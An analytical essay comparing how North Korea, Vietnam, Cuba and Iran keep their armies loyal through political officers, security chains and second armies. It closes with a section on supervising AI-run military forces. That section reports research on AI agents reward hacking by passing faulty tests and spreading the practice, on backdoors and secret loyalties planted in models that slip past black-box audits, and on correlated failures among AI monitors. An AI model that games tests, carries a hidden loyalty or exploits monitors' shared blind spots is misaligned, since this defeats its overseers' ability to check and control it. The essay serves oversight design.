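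The Guards' loyalty tests are also poorly suited to finding spies, because an officer who sells secrets has good reason to attend mosque, praise the Leader and avoid short sleeves.

Failure against Israel has not always ended careers. Hossein Taeb ran the Guards' Intelligence Organization from 2009 to 2022, when Khamenei dismissed him after a failed operation in Turkey and further Israeli assassinations. In August 2026 the new Supreme Leader put him in charge of the Basij and told him to build a "popular intelligence network". Iranian state media understood this to mean watching the population. Taeb had much more experience of that than of protecting commanders.

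### The Guards help choose their supervisor

Under Iran's constitution, the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 elected clerics, chooses the Supreme Leader and is supposed to oversee him. It had chosen a leader only once before, in 1989. In March 2026 it chose Mojtaba Khamenei, the late Leader's son. State media did not say whether the vote was unanimous.

Four Guards veterans reportedly pressed members of the Assembly to choose Mojtaba, and threatened some of them and their families. The Institute for the Study of War, citing reports by The New York Times and IranWire, names the four as Ahmad Vahidi, Taeb, Jafari and Ghalibaf. It argues that Mojtaba then helped the four men in return.

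| Guards veteran | Reportedly pressed the Assembly | Position after the August appointments |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Vahidi | Yes | Guards' commander, a post he had held since March |
| Hossein Taeb | Yes | Head of the Basij |
| Mohammad Ali Jafari | Yes | No new post |
| Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf | Yes | Speaker of parliament, as before |
| Mohsen Rezaei | Not named | Secretary of the Supreme National Security Council |
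| Ali Abdollahi | Not named | Chief of the General Staff |

The appointments fit that argument only loosely. Taeb gained a post, but Vahidi mainly received formal confirmation and a higher rank, and Jafari received nothing. Mojtaba also had vacancies to fill. In *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, Sharifi (2026) counts six military appointments in 48 hours and links them to the gaps left by the war.

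The reported threats do not prove that the Guards decided the vote, either. Mojtaba had been influential under his father and had held the rank of ayatollah since 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Islamic Republic of Iran's Power Centers*. He was also already close to the Guards, having served in the same battalion as Taeb during the war with Iraq.

If the reports are right, however, Iran failed the test of succession, because the generals intervened in the choice of Leader. The Supreme Leader appoints the Guards' clerical and counterintelligence supervisors, so commanders who can frighten the Assembly have some influence over who supervises them. A cleric who objected to one of Vahidi's decisions would need the support of a Leader who may owe Vahidi his position. Vahidi also knows the supervisors' work well, because he took over the Guards' counterintelligence in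 1986.

### Who rules

Some observers think that Guards commanders now govern in Mojtaba's name. He was wounded in the strike that killed his father and has not appeared in public or spoken on radio or television since. A former senior official told Perry that Mojtaba cannot write and that three officials drafted a call for unity issued under his name. The authorities displayed a large, probably AI-generated picture of him at a ceremony in July. Vahidi has opposed President Masoud Pezeshkian's efforts to compromise with the United States. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Vahidi was probably involved in recalling Iran's negotiators from Islamabad in April.

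Azizi, writing on 5 December, argues instead that Mojtaba is consolidating power. He points to Rezaei's appointment in August, which effectively made Rezaei the Leader's representative on matters of war and peace. Rezaei's career supports this view. His relations with Ali Khamenei were strained for decades, so he owes his return to Mojtaba. He is also not among the men who reportedly pressed the Assembly. If Mojtaba wanted to depend less on those men, he would have good reason to promote Rezaei.

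But the appointments would look much the same if a group of Guards officers had agreed on them and issued them in Mojtaba's name. Rezaei is also a Guards veteran, so his rise does not move power away from the Guards as a whole. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli intelligence officer who studies Iran, said in August that it was still unclear whether Iran was becoming a military junta or Mojtaba would accumulate power as his father had. Azizi's view has become more plausible since then, but there is still little direct evidence of what Mojtaba decides himself. If he dismissed Vahidi or Taeb and the Guards accepted it, that would be better evidence.

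## Which designs kept armies loyal

None of the four regimes has lost power to its own army, although their political officers have very different powers. The table compares the four systems and their results on the five tests of loyalty.

| | North Korea | Vietnam | Cuba | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the political officer | The ruling party's departments | The party's bodies in the army | The party's leaders in the armed forces | The Supreme Leader, for the top posts |
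| Can he stop an order? | Yes, by refusing to sign | Not alone, but the party committee can | No | He can make officers reconsider |
| Separate security chain | Yes, though perhaps under the political officers' headquarters | An intelligence service that answers to party leaders | Yes, but under the same minister | Yes, answering to the Supreme Leader |
| Second army | Large guard forces around the leader and capital | No | A small Interior Ministry force and a militia | Yes, the Revolutionary Guards |
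| Economic stakes | Army trading companies, gifts | Army firms such as Viettel | GAESA | Mostly in the Guards |
| Coups | Disputed plot in 1995 | None known | None known | Failed attempt in 1980 |
| Economic collapse | Held, apart perhaps from the Sixth Corps | No collapse, but accepted huge cuts from 1987 | Held after 1989 | Held through sanctions and inflation |
| Repression | No large test known | No large test | Mostly police and Interior Ministry in 2021 | Reported refusals in 1994, mass killing in 2026 |
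| Purges | Accepted | No comparable test | Accepted Ochoa's execution | Coup attempt followed in 1980 |
| Succession | Accepted Kim's son and grandson | Left to the party, where generals have votes | Power went to the armed forces minister | Guards reportedly pressed the clerics who chose |

The systems differ most in whether a political officer can stop an order, which North Korean commissars can do and Cuban political officers cannot. Yet Cuba's army accepted the execution of a popular general, while North Korea had to abolish a whole corps. Vietnam's army obeyed both with commissars and during its 22 years without them. These cases suggest that armies can stay loyal without powerful political officers.

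The four armed forces are also alike in that their senior officers belong to the ruling group or depend on it for their living, and someone other than the commander reports on the troops. These features may not explain the armies' loyalty, because any four surviving regimes will have something in common, and armies that overthrew their rulers may have had the same features.

### Looking beyond the survivors

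Suppose that 50 regimes adopt political officers, 50 do not, and 20 in each group survive. A researcher who looks only at survivors with political officers will find 20 obedient armies and may credit the officers, even though they made no difference. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) criticizes earlier research on counterbalancing for this error, since much of it studied only rulers who stayed in power.

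Failed attempts to introduce political control are easy to miss. Officers dislike having a junior party official countersign their orders, so few rulers can impose the system. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), the political scientist Adam Casey describes three ways of doing it: a revolutionary movement can build its own army, the Soviet Union could impose the system, or a ruler can try it and be lucky enough to survive the army's reaction.

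Casey cites Muammar Gaddafi as an example of luck. Gaddafi narrowly survived a coup attempt in Libya in 1975 and tightened his control after each later one. By the end, his army could not get ammunition without permission from military intelligence. Kwame Nkrumah tried something similar in Ghana, and the army overthrew him in 1966. A list of regimes with these controls firmly in place would include Gaddafi's but might leave out Nkrumah's, making the controls look safer than they are.

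Iran used two of these routes. Its revolutionaries built the Revolutionary Guards themselves, but they inherited the regular army and put clerics into it. Some army officers tried to overthrow the revolutionary government in 1980, and their failure allowed the clerics to tighten control of the army.

### Finding plots and stopping coups

The most direct evidence on political officers comes from the political scientist Austin Matthews, who compared dictatorships worldwide between 1950 and 2010. Matthews found strong evidence that political officers are very good at detecting coup plots but do little to defeat a coup that has begun. Political officers work beside commanders and hear what they say, but usually have no troops to send against them.

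Detection is hard to measure, however. A plot that ends in an arrest before anyone acts may never appear in a list of coups. If a country with political officers has few coup attempts, the officers may have caught the plotters early, or nobody may have wanted to plot. Rulers who can impose political officers on an army are also likely to be stronger than average already.

Matthews's broader comparison is probably a better guide to whether political officers detect plots than the histories of the four countries, because historians mostly hear about the failures. Those histories make political officers look worse at detection than Matthews's results do. Iran's clerics are not known to have helped uncover the Nojeh plot, and the Sixth Corps's political officers either missed the trouble or joined it. However, the broader comparison cannot show how well political officers detected plots in Cuba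 or Vietnam.

Casey studied the question by looking at foreign aid. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), which covers all dictatorships that had a great-power sponsor between 1946 and 2010, finds that only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. In the interview, Casey says that regimes backed by the United States, France or Britain lasted about as long as those with no foreign backer, and that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime. Casey's later book, *Up in Arms*, draws on a study of 280 Cold War autocracies.

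Casey argues that each sponsor built armies like its own. American advisers wanted South Vietnam's army to be professional and independent of politics. That independence made it a rival to President Ngô Đình Diệm, who put political allies in command and built up a paramilitary force, the Civil Guard. In November 1960 American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him, but the Civil Guard held out until loyal troops arrived. The army overthrew him three years later, with American support. Soviet advisers, by contrast, helped their allies' ruling parties control the armed forces.

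The Soviet method combined a commissar, a security officer from the secret police and a drive to recruit soldiers into the party, so its success is weak evidence that political officers alone keep armies loyal. Casey thinks the security officer mattered at least as much as the commissar. Moscow's allies in Eastern Europe also had Soviet troops on or near their soil, so a general planning a coup there had to expect to fight them. Several Soviet clients, including Cuba, had made their own revolutions before the aid came and might have kept their armies loyal without it.

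Preventing coups does not guarantee survival. Islamic State had clerical advisers beside its military commanders and an office for watching its soldiers, according to Literary Hub's *Considering the Lessons of the Cold War*, an extract from Casey's book. It lost its territory to outside enemies rather than to its own commanders. Close political control may have made that defeat more likely. Talmadge (2015) argues in *The Dictator's Army* that measures against coups can reduce an army's fighting power.

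### Second armies

De Bruin's research on counterweights to the army gives the clearest results for any single feature. She used more than 2,200 sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had counterweights.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* describes the book's close study of 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed. Members of a second force resisted mainly because they expected a military government to disband or demote them. This expectation mattered more than any difficulty the plotters had in coordinating.

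Counterweights do not seem to deter coup attempts. Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état*, a summary of an earlier article, says that they were not associated with fewer attempts. In her book, De Bruin found that creating a new counterweight raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. The increase came from new popular militias and intelligence services. New presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because soldiers resent them less. An armed counterweight also raised the risk that a coup attempt would turn into a civil war.

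De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out another explanation for the rise in coup attempts. Rulers who already expect a coup have the most reason to build a second force, so the danger may come before the force. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed the book, also wanted to see how the results change with other measures of counterbalancing. His own research had already left him "unimpressed" with the strategy's ability to prevent coups.

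Iran fits De Bruin's pattern fairly well. The Nojeh plotters struck 14 months after Khomeini founded the Guards, and a group of Guards stopped them, though the purge had also given the plotters a grievance. De Bruin counts Cuba between 1959 and 1965 as a success because its new militarized police did not provoke a coup. But the Interior Ministry's troops cannot explain the army's later obedience, because they were too few to fight it.

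Political officers and second armies therefore protect a ruler in different ways, and a rough calculation shows how they might combine. It starts with a 4 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and a 50 per cent success rate. The success rate is close to the real one, but the other figures are invented. In this example, political officers halve the number of attempts, while a second army raises it by a quarter but cuts the success rate to 20 per cent.

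| Controls | Attempts per year | Success rate | Yearly risk of a successful coup | Chance of avoiding one for 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | 50% | 2% | 45% |
| Political officers | 2% | 50% | 1% | 67% |
| Second army | 5% | 20% | 1% | 67% |
| Both | 2.5% | 20% | 0.5% | 82% |

In this example, either method alone gives the same protection, but a ruler with only a second army faces two and a half times as many coup attempts as one with only political officers, and any attempt could start a civil war. Iran has both methods, and so does North Korea if its guard forces count as a second army. Vietnam has relied on political officers. Cuba has had weak versions of both, so it is the hardest of the four to explain this way.

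More recent work examines when rulers take these measures and what happens during a coup. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their forces without provoking the army to retaliate, and builds on findings that good timing is essential. Gaddafi's experience suggests that the period after a failed coup is a good time to divide the forces, because the most dangerous officers have exposed themselves. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studies presidential guards and the capture of leaders during coups. This is relevant to North Korea, where political officers might discover a plot but would need the Guard Command to fight it.

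### Armies that broke with their rulers

Several armies with political officers have rebelled against their rulers or abandoned them, and political control broke down differently in each.

Ethiopia's army had commissars and security officers on the Soviet model. On 16 May 1989, soon after President Mengistu Haile Mariam left to visit East Germany, his chief of staff, his air force commander and other generals tried to depose him. They shot the defence minister, who had refused to join. Loyal troops surrounded the plotters in the defence ministry, and the revolt in the northern city of Asmara collapsed within days. The commissars and security officers were posted to watch units, but the plot came from the top of the army, where generals could meet without arousing suspicion. Mengistu kept power because other troops fought for him. Two years later he fled as rebel armies closed in on the capital.

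Afghanistan's ruling communist party was split into two factions, Khalq and Parcham, which had been killing and imprisoning each other's members since the 1970s. In March 1990 the defence minister, Shahnawaz Tanai, a Khalq leader, sent aircraft to bomb the presidential palace. He had allied himself with Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, an Islamist commander fighting the government. President Najibullah, a Parcham leader who had run the secret police, defeated the coup, and Tanai escaped to Pakistan. A political officer cannot enforce loyalty to a party whose factions are fighting each other, and one from the commander's own faction may well help him rebel.

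The East German army had political officers throughout. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. The party's leaders were divided, and the Soviet Union was no longer willing to rescue them. Political officers could have pressed soldiers to carry out an order to fire, but none of the leaders was prepared to insist on one, so the army's inaction does not show that its soldiers would have refused to shoot.

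In Romania, political control of the army lasted as long as officers thought the regime would win. On the orders of the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, soldiers fired on crowds in Timișoara on 17 December 1989 and in Bucharest four days later. On 22 December, after the defence minister died, officially by suicide, the army changed sides. Soldiers shot Ceaușescu and his wife on Christmas Day.

The Soviet Union's own controls failed in August 1991, when the defence minister and the head of the KGB joined other officials in detaining Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home. The KGB's special departments existed to report disloyal officers to Moscow, but they answered to one of the plotters. The coup collapsed in three days, partly because troops in the capital were unwilling to attack the Russian parliament.

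Casey's finding that no army ousted a Soviet-backed regime holds in these cases, since the generals who attempted coups in Ethiopia and Afghanistan failed. But the finding covers only coups, and an army can also bring down its rulers by standing aside or, as in Romania, by joining a revolt. Casey adds that post-communist countries have had few military coups. Their armies seem to have learned to obey whoever governed, which is useful for a new democracy but is not the loyalty to the party that their political instructors intended.

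### Loyalty from revolution

The main rival explanation for these armies' loyalty is how their regimes came to power. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that a radical revolution provokes war with its enemies at home and abroad. Some new regimes lose, as the Khmer Rouge did in Cambodia. Those that survive end up with a united ruling elite, strong and loyal security forces, and no rival centres of power such as an old army or an independent church.

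Dictatorships born of violent social revolution lasted nearly three times as long as others on average, according to the book quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Why Social Revolutions Produce Durable Authoritarianism* (2022). Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, which covers all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015, not just those that survived.

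However, the book analyses only 20 revolutionary regimes, so a few very long-lived ones can raise the average a good deal. One of its three causes of survival, a loyal security apparatus, is also close to what it is supposed to explain. Martin Dimitrov's review of *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023) also raises the possibility that the cause is communist rule, which normally includes political officers, rather than revolution. Of the six regimes with all three advantages, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Albania were clearly communist, and many scholars count Angola as communist too. Dimitrov thinks most of Eastern Europe's communist regimes also had all three, although the book leaves them out and scholars do not usually call them revolutionary.

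Vietnam and Cuba fit the theory best of the four. Their armies grew out of revolutionary forces that won power, which would explain why the later rules for political officers made little visible difference.

The theory explains North Korea badly. Levitsky and Way exclude it because the regime began under foreign control. Its army did start with Soviet advisers, but the Korean War later created the kind of threat their theory requires. Casey's account also fits North Korea poorly. Soviet control explains how the country's rulers acquired an obedient army, but not why the regime has outlived the Soviet Union by 35 years while most of the other regimes Moscow created collapsed.

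Iran is a mixed case. Its regime has lasted without all three advantages, according to the review. The revolution and the war with Iraq could explain the Guards' loyalty, but they poorly explain the loyalty of the regular army, which the clerics inherited from the Shah. Even the Guards reportedly refused orders at Qazvin in 1994 and helped choose the Supreme Leader in 2026.

A revolution also becomes a weaker explanation for an army's loyalty as its veterans die. Most serving officers in Vietnam and Cuba are too young to have fought for their party's rise to power. If they share the founders' loyalty, it must have been passed on through recruitment, schooling and promotion, and political officers do much of that work. The two explanations may therefore depend on each other, because a revolution would let a ruler put political officers in the army, and those officers would help keep it loyal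 later.

### Money, purges and foreign enemies

Patronage explains why Cuban generals who run hotels, or North Korean generals who receive imported luxuries, would defend the government, but it explains other cases badly. Cuba's army obeyed in the early 1990s, when its businesses were still small. Vietnam's army accepted deep cuts in the late 1980s, although it gained businesses in return. Iran's regular army has stayed obedient despite having worse benefits than the Revolutionary Guards.

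Purges can prevent coups or provoke them. Matthews (2022) argues that how a dictator conducts a purge can affect both the risk of a coup and the regime's survival. According to Casey, Stalin had 60 per cent of his most senior officers executed without provoking a coup attempt, because secret policemen were already in the units. Iran's purge came before its new rulers had built such controls, and a coup attempt followed. Purges also cannot explain the loyalty of Vietnam's army, which had no comparable purge between 1982 and 2005.

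Foreign threats explain the loyalty of the North Korean and Cuban armies fairly well, but they don't explain South Vietnam. Its officers faced a very dangerous enemy and still overthrew their government in 1963, and half a dozen more changes of regime followed. A possible explanation comes from McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which a coup is more attractive when the country has a better chance of beating its foreign enemy. American protection raised that chance, so South Vietnam's generals could fight over the government without expecting to lose the country immediately. North Korea and Cuba lost their protector in 1991, which lowered their chances against their enemies and made a coup less attractive.

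The model assumes that a rebel must go on to beat the outside enemy, so an enemy deters a coup only if the plotters cannot come to terms with it. The Ethiopian and Afghan generals' rebellions therefore do not necessarily contradict the model, even though they came as Soviet support was shrinking. In Afghanistan, Tanai had made a deal with one of the government's enemies, and the Ethiopian plotters hoped to negotiate an end to their war. Foreign threats do not explain why Vietnam's army kept obeying after 1991, when the danger had eased.

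### How strong the evidence is for each feature

There is moderately strong evidence that having political officers of any kind helps prevent coup attempts. Matthews's comparison supports this directly and Casey's indirectly, but both findings may partly reflect the strength of the regimes that were able to install political officers. There is little reason to think that these officers can make an army fire on a crowd or save a regime that is visibly losing.

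There is only weak evidence that appointing political officers from outside the army keeps it loyal, though it seems sensible that a supervisor should not owe his career to the people he supervises. Cuba's political instructors came from within the armed forces, and China mixes political and command careers even at the top. Lim reports that five of the Chinese air force's political commissars had earlier held senior commands and three later became its commander.

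The evidence that armies stay loyal because political officers can stop an order is weaker still. Vietnam took this power away and later restored much of it without any visible effect on loyalty, and Cuba never gave it to political officers. Requiring a political officer to co-sign orders must make it harder to move troops in secret, but an officer who only hears of an illegal order can also report it, and the signature adds no protection if the political officer is part of the plot.

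Case histories give moderate support to the use of a separate security chain. Security officers probably exposed the Sixth Corps, and they carried out Stalin's purges. But no comparison described here separates their effect from that of political officers. They can also fail in the same way as political officers, as Iran's did when two military intelligence officers joined the Nojeh plot. De Bruin's results suggest that new intelligence services may provoke the army they are meant to watch.

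Of these designs, a second army has the best evidence, but only for making coups fail. It may increase the number of coup attempts, and a force strong enough to defeat the army can also pressure the ruler, as Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly did in 2026.

The evidence from the four countries that economic stakes kept armies loyal is circumstantial. In all four, the army or its leaders have profited from the regime, so there is no case without such profits for comparison.

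## What could carry over to supervising automated forces

Political officers supervise people, who fear punishment, want promotion and talk to one another. Automated forces are armed or security forces in which AI systems do work that once needed soldiers, who could refuse an order. Near Qazvin in 1994, Iran's rulers reportedly had to fly in other units because local troops refused to act against a crowd. With enough armed drones, the rulers would not have needed the local troops or the units they flew in.

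Automation could also help a plotter keep a secret. In the earlier example of a North Korean regiment's illegal march, 99 people shared the secret, and there was almost no chance that all of them would keep it. If machines replaced everyone below the division's headquarters, only the commander, the commissar and the head of security would have to keep quiet. If each person still had a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all three would is 0.95³, or 86 per cent.

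That example exaggerates, because people would still have to repair, load and reprogram the machines, and some of them might refuse or talk. Machines can also record every order they receive, whereas plotters' private conversations leave few traces. These records are useful only if they reach someone willing to act on them.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the best-known case for worrying about this. The research group Forethought published it in April 2025. The paper argues from the fact that seizing power, or keeping it illegally, has always required many people to cooperate. If AI systems can do those people's work, a very small group could do so without them.

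The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might insist on military systems that obey him personally, even if his orders are illegal. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve an institution but advances that person's interests. Or a few people might have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The people who might do these things include the leaders of AI companies as well as politicians and generals, whereas in the four armies no outside supplier could decide whom the soldiers obeyed.

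*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) examines how an attacker might plant such a loyalty. It distinguishes this loyalty from a simpler backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Backdoors are already feasible. In one experiment the paper cites, 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to create one, even in a model with 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models lacked the abilities to scheme for someone without a trigger, but might soon acquire them.

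Something simpler might be enough for a coup. Banerjee and Aarne mention a backdoor that makes a weapon avoid targets with a certain marking. If plotters painted that marking on their own vehicles, the automated forces guarding the capital would let them through.

Some critics add that the paper should not separate the danger of people using AI to seize power from the danger of AI seizing power for itself. Anyone who used AI this way would have to trust it with a great deal of force, which badly designed systems could use to take over.

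### Three supervisors with a shared flaw

Automated forces could be supervised through three separate reporting chains, as North Korea's military is. The military command, the model's developer and an outside inspector could each keep their own records of what a force was doing and send them to different headquarters, though it would be difficult to keep the three independent.

If three supervisors each miss a plot 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three miss it 0.1³ of the time, or 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that something disables them all at once, such as a flaw in software they share or a ruler who appoints them all. The chance that nobody notices the plot would then be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times as high.

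| Number of supervisors | Each misses | Chance of a shared failure | All miss the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | None | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 1% | 1.1% |

Reducing the failure that the supervisors share would help, but hiring seven more supervisors or making the original three ten times better would barely help. Iran was exposed to shared failure in 2019, when Ali Khamenei had appointed the heads of all three lines.

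These numbers are invented, but AI systems do fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Each model got roughly a third of 1,000 items wrong. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were wrong together on 51. (That this is also 5.1 per cent is a coincidence.)

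Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Three supervisors with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.7, and adding more could never raise the total above 2.6. But the task was very different from spotting a plot. In addition, an answer counted as wrong if most human annotators disagreed with it, and many of the items were ambiguous.

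### A second force from another developer

Rulers who distrust their army keep a second one, and a government could similarly buy models from competing developers. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even across companies.

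*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models improved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Mixing models still has some value. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), combining different models worked better than running one model several times, though majority voting brought less than half the benefit it would have if the models had failed independently. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from another model family shared just as many errors with the model it was checking as an auditor from the same family did. A defence ministry would therefore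 have to measure how its models fail rather than assume that models from different makers fail differently.

These studies are about honest mistakes. If an insider planted a loyalty in one company's model, it should not appear in a rival's, so using a second developer may protect better against a traitor than against ordinary error. A second developer would help less if the attacker had poisoned public data that both companies used. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case in which a researcher hid text in public code repositories and DeepSeek's R1 model absorbed it in training.

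A second automated force would also lack the fear of being disbanded that led human forces to resist coups in De Bruin's cases. It would resist only if someone had written that into its instructions and its operators did not override that instruction.

### A power to stop but not to command

Trotsky's commissars could delay an order they thought treasonable but could not issue their own. The equivalent for an automated force is an official who can halt a mission but not start or redirect one. The evidence that this power kept armies loyal is weak, but the power might matter more in a force that has no soldiers who could refuse an order.

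An obvious obstacle is that a drone swarm makes decisions too fast for an official to review each one, as a commissar can with orders to move a regiment. The official would have to approve whole missions instead. People also tend to trust machines too much. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but *The information space around military AI is being weaponized against us* cites research in which human supervisors often deferred to automated systems that were wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that human reviewers are valuable because people and models fail in different ways, but that a badly organised review can easily destroy the independence of their judgments.

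AI reviewers with the power to stop work have not done well either. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software had to catch 95 per cent of cases while keeping costs below a limit. It could not do both, so the experiment measured how the agents traded safety against money. With the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents wrote the software than when one agent wrote it alone. Adding reviewers who could reject each part of the work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

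In the teams, each agent tended to keep to its own part of the job. Agents tested the whole system less often, and those that found harm were less likely to fix it. The most reliable remedy was a written safety document combined with a "safety lead", an agent with authority to change any file. A supervisor who approves orders one at a time could likewise miss their combined effect.

These results carry over to automated forces only partly. All the models were Anthropic's, and the same model that did so badly on sepsis showed a gap of only 3 points when teams built a news recommender. The agents were cooperating and none had a hidden loyalty, so the experiment is better evidence about neglect than about plots. If someone were plotting, a safety lead who can change anything would be a risk, because whoever controlled the lead would control the whole system.

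### Testing before deployment

North Korean and Iranian officers need political approval before promotion, and a model could need a similar approval before deployment. Unlike a promotion board, testers can put the same model through thousands of situations, including an illegal order to fire on a crowd, and one set of tests covers every identical copy.

A model with a backdoor may behave well until it meets the trigger, much as an ambitious Iranian officer may act devout at mosque. When Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician in certain situations, outside testing mostly missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data found signs of it. Approval would also go out of date quickly, because an engineer can change a model overnight, whereas a colonel is much the same person after promotion. Testers would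 therefore have to approve every new version.

Testing one agent at a time is not enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent cheated when a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

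Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

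Military testers should therefore test agents in groups and include cases where one agent has already broken a rule. It is unclear how often such cases would arise in practice, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. All the tasks were programming problems, and passing a faulty test is very different from joining a coup. Not every model behaved this way. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

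### Who writes the instructions

Doctrine may be too easy to control in automated forces. Iran's Revolutionary Guards rely on thousands of instructors to teach it, whereas a new instruction to a model can reach every copy at once, and small changes can have large effects. In one of Vaid's experiments, adding a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests increased cheating by agents from 4 of 68 cases to 30 of 68.

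If the Guards' leaders wanted to teach their men to ignore the law, all the instructors who taught them would know. One engineer with the right access might be able to make a model ignore the law without anyone else noticing. A sensible safeguard is to require several offices to approve any change to a military model's instructions, and to keep a record that no single office can alter. Banerjee and Aarne propose similar records of what training data developers used and where it came from.

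### Paying the operators and watching the supervisors

Economic stakes can help keep the people who run automated forces loyal, but they have no effect on the machines, which have no income to lose. Automation could still make it cheaper for a ruler to buy the loyalty he needs. A fund of $50 million a year could pay 5,000 officers $10,000 each, or 50 operators $1 million each. But a rival might also find the operators easier to bribe, because there are so few of them.

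Supervisors whom nobody else is allowed to watch would be more dangerous in an automated force than in an army. North Korea's security agencies are reportedly barred from bugging political officers, but a corrupt commissar can protect only his own division. If one model monitored an entire automated force, the engineers who maintained it could make it miss misconduct throughout the force. Someone outside the engineers' organisation would need access to the model's code and records, and the staff to examine them.

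### The Pentagon's new command and its dispute with Anthropic

The United States is bringing its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

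A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating. Vincent (2026) writes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the two officials in charge of the project report directly to Hegseth. The deadlines Vincent lists concern careers, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, and none creates a supervisor outside the chain of command. Existing inspectors general and congressional committees would still have authority over the command.

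Congress must authorise a new combatant command by law, which gives it a chance to demand more. But the memo says that if Congress does not pass legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If Hegseth does that, much of the work could go ahead before Congress sets any conditions.

The Pentagon has also fought a supplier's attempt to limit how the military uses AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Hegseth summoned the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to a blog post, *PENTAGON-ANTHROPIC CLASH REACHES INFLECTION POINT* (2026), Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful use" or be designated a supply-chain risk.

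The Pentagon then made the designation under two different laws, and the courts have split over it. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

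Anthropic was asking for something close to a power to keep its models out of some military operations, without the power to direct any. The government can reasonably object to giving an unelected company that power, especially since a company that can alter a military model could also train a hidden loyalty into it. But if the only limit is "all lawful use", the executive's own lawyers will usually decide first what is lawful, and a court may not hear the question until long after the operation.

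### Protecting citizens from rulers

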